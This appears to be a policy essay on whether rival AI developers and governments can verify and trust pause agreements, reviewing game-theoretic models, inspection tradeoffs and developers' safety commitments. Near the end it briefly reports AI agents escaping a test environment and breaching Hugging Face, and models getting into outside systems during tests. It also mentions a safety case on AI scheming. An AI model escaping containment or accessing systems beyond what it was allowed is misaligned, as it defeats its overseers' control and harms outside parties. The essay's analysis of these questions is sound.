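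Monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a government that expects its rival to advance does better to advance too. At the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, a government certain of its rival's restraint is indifferent between complying and cheating, so the trust threshold is 100%. With Gan's payoffs, monitoring halfway between the minimum and the maximum lowers the threshold at the start of the pause to about 54%. The maximum lowers it to about 36%, but at that level monitoring costs as much as cooperation is worth. Two governments that were sure of each other's restraint would choose the minimum, as Gan assumes, but more suspicious ones would need to spend more.

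### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, the gap in capability between the two countries stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out in month 24 starts from the same capability as one that breaks out on the first day, but with four times the research capacity, so it reaches the leader's frozen level much faster.

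At first the follower needs 12 months to catch up, although it is only six months behind. Much of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at the start and fades as it draws closer and has less to copy, so the last stretch is slow. As computing power grows, the catch-up time falls and deterrence becomes more expensive:

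| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1, so a government stops paying for monitoring once its payoff from the monitored pause falls below 1. This happens at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. Monitoring could still deter a breakout in month 24, but neither government would pay for it.

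The date changes a good deal with the terms:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| none | 18.9 |
| restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| monitoring costs twice as much | never |

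With cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying after month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, because a state that cheats can then no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. The figure does not mean that cooperation fails at that point.

Safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous. In the basic example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement commits it to match the leader's rate, the risk of catastrophe falls by about a third in Gan's simulation of the full pause. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both governments will spend more to prevent it. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but it would have to raise that cost by 27% to cancel the benefit.

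### When the rivals are nearly equal

A government has less time to respond if its rival is nearly its equal. Suppose the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. Its progress doesn't slow as it closes in, and it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either side will accept, so the agreement can't begin. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement possible, since a window of about 3.5 months would then be enough.

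If the two countries are equal in capability as well, a secret advance puts the country that cheats ahead on the first day. No amount of monitoring can prevent that, so whether cooperation is supportable depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress would be decisive, no agreement is supportable at the base cost. If the decisive lead is 12 months, cooperation is supportable until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8.

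Unequal prospects in a race also shorten the agreement. In the basic example, each government expects half of the strategic control if both race. If the leader instead expects 60%, and the pause preserves that advantage, the follower has less to gain from complying, and the last month in which the agreement can be supported falls from 18.9 to 2.9.

This gives some support to Alexander's idea of an enforced tie. If the leader would still get 60% in a race but the agreement guaranteed each side half, cooperation could be sustained until about month 17, with Gan's other figures unchanged. The leader would give up part of its advantage but still get 2.5 from the pause, before subtracting monitoring costs, compared with 1.24 from racing. The guarantee would be hard to make believable, because the leader would have to honour it years later.

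### Too much danger and too little

Fear of a race can weaken a pause, because deterrence depends on a threat to restart, and a government that fears a race enough won't carry out that threat. With Gan's payoffs, a government would rather let its rival win than restart once it puts the chance of catastrophe from a two-sided race above 53%. Fudenberg and Koh's companies face the same problem when retaliation is too dangerous.

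The 40% risk in the payoff table is well below the risk in Gan's simulations, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The full pause reduces that to 2.3%. With the simulated figures, the leader's threat is not credible for the first 6.1 months. After that, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation is supportable until month 10.4. In Gan's milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the beginning, but avoiding the race is worth so little that support for monitoring ends almost at once.

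The base case of 18.9 months therefore depends on a level of danger between these two, and on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. The values he puts on survival and control are not based on evidence, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a real agreement would last.

### How Plan A fares

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as the base case allows. But Plan A estimates that a government using the hidden 1.5% of its chips would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage, while Gan's follower catches up within a year. Part of the difference is that Plan A considers how long a secret project would take to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, while Gan's follower only has to catch up with a rival that has stopped advancing.

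The amount of hidden computing power explains less of the difference than one might expect. The follower in Gan's model advances its whole programme, but its own research amounts to what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. It catches up quickly because it copies the leader and its computing power keeps growing. Without copying, it would need about 20 months to catch up by Gan's equations. Without copying or growth, it would need more than three years, and that time would not shrink as the pause went on.

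Under Plan A, joint control of new chips is therefore as important as finding existing ones. A hidden stockpile that never grows poses a fairly constant threat. But the plan also makes research transparent, which could help a secret project copy the leader.

The declared chips are a threat too. Plan A lets countries build enormous amounts of computing power but restricts how they use it. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports Tom Davidson's objection that this adds "dry tinder", because governments could quickly turn the extra computing power to capabilities research if the agreement broke down. The paper suggests a variant that limits computing power itself, which the plan's authors think would also be easier to enforce. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing. But the world would then have less computing power for everything else, including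 the safety research and economic growth that are meant to make Plan A attractive.

Gan's model is probably too pessimistic in treating the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the leader's frozen level. In Gan's own simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for military purposes.

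In other respects the model is too optimistic. Like Fudenberg and Koh's model, it has no false alarms. Its monitoring cost covers only resources, not the harm that inspection can do to a country's security. The model also treats each review of the agreement separately, though Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, as in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game.

### Verification or rules built into chips

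Aarne and Petrie reach a more hopeful conclusion about stability with a simpler model. They study a proposed device, a tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip, that could prove what the chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. They set the value of a lasting agreement at 1 and the value of winning a race at W. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and x is the first cheat's chance of winning otherwise, the agreement is stable when

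W(1 − D)x < 1.

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. A government then cheats only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, that threshold drops to 56%, but raising the risk of catastrophe to one in three would bring it back to about 75%.

We can compare this with Gan's result by assuming that a cheat who escapes detection always wins and that one discovered in time has an even chance of winning. Inspectors would then have to discover 52% of breakouts if winning is worth 1.5, and 89% if it is worth 2. Neither model requires certain detection, but both depend heavily on how much more a government values winning than sharing, which its rival can only guess.

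The models differ on whether a higher risk of catastrophe discourages cheating. Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that no head start makes cheating worthwhile once that risk exceeds 1 − 1/W, which is one third when W is 1.5. (They print the threshold as 1/W, which doesn't follow from the inequality.) In Gan's model, a high risk can undermine the agreement, because the betrayed government may prefer to lose rather than join a catastrophic race. Aarne and Petrie rule this out by assuming that losing and catastrophe are equally bad, which they admit is unrealistic. A government would probably rather lose to a rival than risk everyone's destruction, so Gan's model seems more realistic here.

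Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips can run anything, but each government proves to the other that it is keeping the rules. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, and no government can change the rules alone.

Aarne and Petrie judge that verification would probably be more stable than rules built into chips. A government that found a way around the rules could race while its rival's chips were still restricted, and the rival would need time to lift the restrictions. In Gan's example, even a two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by eight months. Under verification, the rival can respond as soon as it learns of the breach.

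That same freedom makes a verification-based agreement dangerous if it fails. Both sides would have large stocks of unrestricted chips that they could immediately use for methods the agreement had forbidden. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the prospect of a dangerous race might discourage cheating. They would reconsider their preference if a few hours of cheating could win a decisive advantage, because even near-instant detection would come too late. They did not find this plausible in 2025.

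They also describe a compromise in which chips refuse the most dangerous kinds of training, while governments share verifiable test results for other powerful models. This would slow the most dangerous work if the agreement collapsed, but each government would still want a quick way to lift the restrictions on its own chips in case the other had already done so.

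## The case against relying on transparency

Sceptics have four reasons to doubt that rivals will take fewer risks if disclosure and verification help them know more about each other, as advocates expect. News of a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous, and inspectors can learn things that would help an attacker. A warning about risk can look like a trick to slow a competitor down. Finally, hostile states may have to rely on threats because neither will believe what the other discloses.

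### Knowing where a rival stands

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

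Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With n teams, the equilibrium level of safety depends on what they know, though it can never exceed 1:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, they all choose s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so weak teams cut the most corners.
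- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 show why a small lead is dangerous. If the leader's safety is above Δ, the second team can overtake the leader by being less careful and still have some chance of success, which is better than the 0 it gets by losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ. The second team could then win only by giving up all precautions, which would gain it nothing.

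Making capabilities public raises the risk of disaster when the teams are close and lowers it when one is far ahead. Suppose µ is 2 and the two teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.95 and the risk of disaster is 5%. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. But if the second team's capability is only 0.5, the leader takes full precautions when both are public.

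Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but it isn't a realistic choice for companies that test their own models every day. The practical choice is between the last two columns, where the case for secrecy is weaker. In the top row, hiding capabilities lowers the risk from 42% to 33%, while halving enmity and keeping everything public lowers it to 23%. With five teams, secrecy makes almost no difference. In the bottom row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters more relative to skill, public information is safer.

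The model also leaves out the main reason for wanting transparency, which is to support agreements, because its teams can't make any. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make trust and agreement harder. Teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas a government enforcing a pause wants to know whether its rival has stopped. But an inspector who checks whether a rival has stopped will probably also learn something about its capabilities.

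Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They study two states, and the chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

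In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) is above 6 and safer when it is below. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part, so two evenly matched states gain little by cutting corners and can stay careful even when they know they are level. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they expect to be behind, and these states become careful more slowly as decisiveness falls.

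The history of missiles shows how secrecy can start a race. In 1957 Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rapidly built more missiles of its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, but by 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

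Publicity had the opposite effect in the space race, because the two sides were close. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build their own. These cases illustrate the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them for that purpose, and the comparison of four missiles with 40 concerns stockpiles more than unsafe research.

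One account of the atomic bomb's development suggests that transparency becomes riskier as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, American spending rose sharply, and caution declined. If AI follows the same course, openness will be safest while winning still looks distant, but governments will be most tempted to demand it later. But nobody has measured how decisive winning the AI race would be, and hype can make states act as though it would be more decisive than it is.

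Other models differ on what a laggard does when it knows it is far behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, holds off using a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and colleagues in which a wide gap increases the risk if the rivals are bitter enemies. So telling a desperate government that it is losing may not persuade it to give up.

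Laboratory evidence gives the sceptics some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. They did not vary what players knew about each other, so the experiment can't show whether hiding a rival's moves would have made players more careful.

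The best reply to the sceptics is that openness can do more than reveal who is ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each gain from arriving early but bear only part of the danger that their speed adds. In an illustrative example, three racing labs get through the takeoff, a period of very rapid AI progress, in 18 months. A common rule on the share of resources they put into research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to this coordinated pace without the rule, because none could get ahead.

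Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn that a rival is close, while teams in Gan's model learn what the rival knows, which removes the lead they were racing for. This requires full openness, because a lab that kept one important finding to itself would have a lead again. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a weaker form of openness. It provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan finds that it doesn't slow the race in the model, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up.

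Another option is a pact, modelled in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside authority to enforce it. Knowing who is ahead would then give the two sides a basis for a bargain, although the leader would have to give a rival something valuable.

### What inspectors would learn

Inspection can fail even when both sides want an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. They found this tradeoff in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the great powers before the Second World War,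 and in the Cold War.

The Soviet missile bluff shows why a state might refuse inspection even if it had nothing illegal to hide. Inspectors in 1961 could have calmed American fears by reporting only four intercontinental missiles, but they would also have revealed how little the Soviet Union could do to retaliate against an American attack.

We can write the tradeoff as two conditions, using the inspection game from the previous section. In that game, a government got C = 2.5 by complying, T = 3.2 by cheating undetected and R = 1 in a race. Let x be the share of its activities that inspectors see. They catch a cheat with probability dx, where d measures how easily they can recognise forbidden work. Being seen costs the government Lx in lost security, whether it is honest or not. An agreement then needs

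dx ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.32 to deter cheating, and

Lx ≤ C − R = 1.5 to be worth joining.

The numbers for d and L below are illustrative:

| Forbidden work | d | L | Share inspectors must see | Security lost | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy to recognise, few secrets nearby | 1 | 2 | 32% | 0.6 | yes |
| easy to recognise, many secrets nearby | 1 | 4 | 32% | 1.3 | barely |
| hard to recognise, few secrets nearby | 0.5 | 2 | 64% | 1.3 | barely |
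| hard to recognise, many secrets nearby | 0.5 | 4 | 64% | 2.5 | no |

The pattern in the table matches an argument Vaynman later made with Tristan Volpe about technologies with both civilian and military uses. They say arms control is most likely to succeed if inspectors can tell the two uses apart and if the technology isn't integrated into the rest of a country's military and economy.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this argument to AI. They think that controls on AI in general would probably fail, because both civilians and militaries will use the same systems widely. They are more hopeful about controls on superintelligence. A project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, so disclosing them would give rivals no information they couldn't already get. Governments could reveal even less by keeping military AI systems out of the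 data centres that inspectors visit. Also, no economy or army will depend on superintelligence until someone builds it.

They also expect states to accept considerable exposure, because they consider a race so dangerous. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The trust threshold is therefore 1/9, about 11%, and a state would accept a security loss of up to 9 in exchange for mutual restraint, compared with 1.5 in the example above.

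This reply is less convincing about recognising forbidden work. AI companies build their most capable systems as commercial products and also use them for research, so a project aimed at superintelligence might look much like ordinary business for a long time. Katzke and Futerman note that their argument depends on very large training runs, and that control would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

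Their payoffs also depend on governments sharing their view of the danger. They describe a case in which even a government that shares it might still build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it first, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The United States will then go ahead. Restraint would be the better choice only under a deal that reduced the risk from China to below 10%, and such a deal again requires China to allow inspections.

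The fear that inspectors or spies will steal secrets is reasonable. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which participants acted as governments and AI companies. Theft of trained models or of the methods behind them was among the most common events. Players take risks that officials might not, but a stolen model is easy to copy and impossible to take back. Technical methods that reveal only whether a state is complying would reduce L, and much of the case for verification depends on them.

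### Warnings that look like tactics

A developer may find evidence that AI is about to become dangerous and warn its rivals. If they respond by slowing down, the developer gains ground on them, so they have reason to suspect that it has exaggerated.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies two competing labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show the other lab its evidence.

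The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they will act, and even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a safety project costs a lab 1 unit and prevents a catastrophe that would cost it 5. If both labs act together, the project is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 20%. A lab that acts alone also loses its position, worth another 2, so it waits until the risk exceeds 60%. If both labs know that the risk is 50%, each would gladly act with the other, but neither will act alone. This is an assurance game again, and better evidence about the danger won't solve it unless the labs also expect each other to respond.

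Second, labs that choose what to disclose in order to make a warning look more severe undermine trust in everything they share. Milgrom's salesman had the opposite motive and reported the facts that made his product look good, but rival labs, like his buyers, don't know what they haven't been shown.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a lab which finds danger always says so. A lab that finds none raises a false alarm with probability f, to slow its rival. After a warning, the rival should put the chance of danger at

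0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9f).

If f is zero, the rival can be certain that the warning is true. If f is 25%, the chance that it is true is only 31%, which is enough for two labs acting together in the example above but much too low for a lab acting alone. To raise that chance to 60%, the rival would need to be able to expose about 70% of false alarms. The paper similarly concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence for itself.

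This is a serious problem for voluntary disclosure, since a lab may be ignored when its information matters most. It is less serious for verification, because labs could agree in advance on which tests count as a warning and let outsiders repeat them. Nobody could then pick the evidence after seeing the results. The paper takes a step towards this with a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for AI scheming, where a system covertly pursues its own aims.

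A lab could also make its warning more believable by funding the safety project before asking its rival to do the same. A lab that was exaggerating would be less willing to send such a costly signal. But an honest lab would have to give up its position in the race before its rival does, which the trap discourages.

### Deterrence instead of trust

Some strategists think that governments should plan for a world in which they never trust each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Neither side has to believe the other's promises, because each knows that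 the other could stop its project and would want to.

In the earlier sections, Fudenberg and Koh's firms and Gan's governments punish cheating by racing. If a race is dangerous enough, nobody believes that they would carry out this threat. A threat to sabotage can remain believable even then, because sabotage stops the dangerous project without starting a second one.

But deterrence of this kind still needs information. A state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about, so without invited inspectors it must rely on spies and satellites. It also has to judge when a rival is about to succeed. The LessWrong post *towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that rivals have an incentive to act pre-emptively because this tipping point is hard to detect. Suppose a state rates the harm of being dominated at 10, and the expected harm of an attack that would prevent it at 2. The state would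 attack once it thought there was more than a 20% chance that its rival was about to succeed. Four in five attacks launched at that threshold would hit a rival that wasn't close to succeeding. A government facing such a rival has a strong reason to open its data centres, if only to show that it isn't worth attacking.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of pre-emptive attack is a reason to cooperate. They think a state could race without serious risk of war only if its nuclear-armed rivals didn't know what superintelligence could do, if it could hide its progress from them, or if they believed they might win. They argue that rivals' ignorance would contradict the usual reason for racing, which is that rivals are racing too, and that such a large project is unlikely to stay hidden. Rivals would believe they might win only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spend on safety.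 Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because rivals will keep up by stealing the research if their spies can get in, and may attack if they can't.

Supporters of a treaty respond to the claim that trust is unavailable by arguing that an agreement can produce it. They think verification might only need to establish some initial trust, which would grow as each state saw the other comply. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* similarly recommends that nations set achievable milestones and gradually make them more demanding, leading to a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight.

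In Kydd's model, an opportunist will readily copy small early cooperative steps, so a record of kept promises is better evidence of good faith if some of those promises were tempting to break. Katzke and Futerman also concede that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs between states when survival is at stake.

The role-playing games give some support to both sides. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, trust was hard to secure and deception was common. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. These findings come from the recollections of the three lead facilitators, who came to see an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and nondemocratic governments as critical.

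Such a guarantee would reduce how much the loser stands to lose, which means less enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and it would weaken the motive for a pre-emptive attack. But it would come from the state that had just won, so the loser would need some reason to think the winner would honour it.

Governments can combine deterrence with agreement. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project also describes how the threat of sabotage could sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Sabotage could be the penalty for breaking a verified agreement, and inspectors could supply better evidence of violations than spies can. The sceptics' case is strongest where inspectors can't get in, or where a state would rather risk an attack than admit them.

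### The facts in dispute

The four views of how developers and governments can earn trust differ partly because they make different guesses about four matters of fact:

- **Do developers keep promises that become expensive?** Advocates of costly signals and of public pledges need the penalties for breaking a promise to hold when a competitor pulls ahead. If companies simply rewrite their commitments, outsiders have learned little from them.
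- **Can outsiders vouch for a developer?** Evaluators would need enough access and skill to find what a company wants to hide, and enough independence to report it. Otherwise disclosure is only as reliable as the company that makes it.
- **Can checks protect secrets?** If inspectors can establish that a state or company is complying without learning much else, Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff loses most of its force. If they can't, many agreements that both sides want will fail.
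- **Can rival states persuade each other?** Advocates of verification expect governments to accept evidence of each other's restraint and act on it. If governments dismiss such evidence as deception, they will fall back on deterrence.

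## How developers' promises and disclosures have held up

Several promises by developers have now become hard to keep, so whether developers keep such promises is the easiest of these disputes to test. In each case, it helps to ask what the company promised, what it stood to lose by breaking its promise, and what it did. If the company made a sacrifice, outsiders also need to ask whether a company that cared nothing for safety would have done the same.

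### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and nobody set up a system to monitor compliance.

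In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no items taken word for word from the commitments. A company got a point if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the item required. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-item pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

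The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic second with 80%, and Apple last with 13%. The scores varied even more between promises:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% |

(The paper also gives 22.9% for model weights. But 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds, so the average can't be higher than 21%.)

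Companies did best on the promises that also help them sell their products. Every company reports what its models can do, which also serves as advertising. The score for marking AI-generated content is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed by default, but it was still 84% among the eight that do make them. Companies did much worse on security, which is expensive and rarely visible to customers.

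But the scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The study also can't show that the promises changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the second group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

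The promises that 20 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this, which must be among the easiest promises for an AI company to keep. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework by November 2025.

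The companies that did publish frameworks kept a lot of discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also finds that vague commitments make compliance hard to judge, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so it can set them high enough that it never has to stop.

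### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability. If the safeguards fell behind, it required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic removed this pledge on 24 February 2026.

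Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Tests were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt regulation, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
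- **The later safeguards might be impossible for one company.** RAND had described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain the company's underlying worry that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

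Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It now promises a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. It will also try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have stopped believing safety commitments from any AI company. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the policy at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they regret losing the signal that a real pause would have sent about how seriously Anthropic took the danger. If Anthropic instead admits an unacceptable risk in a report and justifies going ahead, that won't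 have the same effect. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed this if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct that impression.

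Outsiders probably learned little about Anthropic's sincerity from the revision. In an assurance game, even an honest developer abandons restraint once it expects its rivals to race, just as an opportunist would. The revision is therefore consistent with both Anthropic's account of itself and its critics' account.

Anthropic changed its pledge before it reached the higher capability levels, so nobody saw whether it would have paused. Outsiders learned more about the pledge itself. If a company can rewrite a promise, the promise restrains it only as much as the smaller of two penalties, one for breaking the promise and one for rewriting it. Suppose a company would lose 5 in reputation by breaking a pledge, lose 0.5 by rewriting it, and gain 1 by abandoning restraint. The company would rewrite the pledge and never face the penalty of 5.

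Anthropic's decision to revise the pledge openly is some evidence of candour, because an insincere company could have kept the pledge for the sake of its reputation and used the escape clause later. But a company that expected to break its pledge soon would also prefer to change the policy first. Anthropic's list of policy versions shows three further revisions by 26 May 2026, so anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy has to keep checking which version is in force.

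### The pauses of 2026

Some developers did hold back in 2026, at a real sacrifice. After its agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models it intended to release. Anthropic took similar steps after its models got into outside systems during tests.

| Step | What stopped | For how long |
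|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | reinforcement learning on models intended for release | two weeks |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August |
| Anthropic's halt | outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | several weeks |
| OpenAI's second pause | training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI's shelved release | the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | no new date |

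OpenAI had promised only to respond "appropriately" to unacceptable risks, including by slowing or stopping. It says the first pause carried out this commitment. The promise was vague enough to be hard to break, and there was no fixed penalty for breaking it.

Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. But smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

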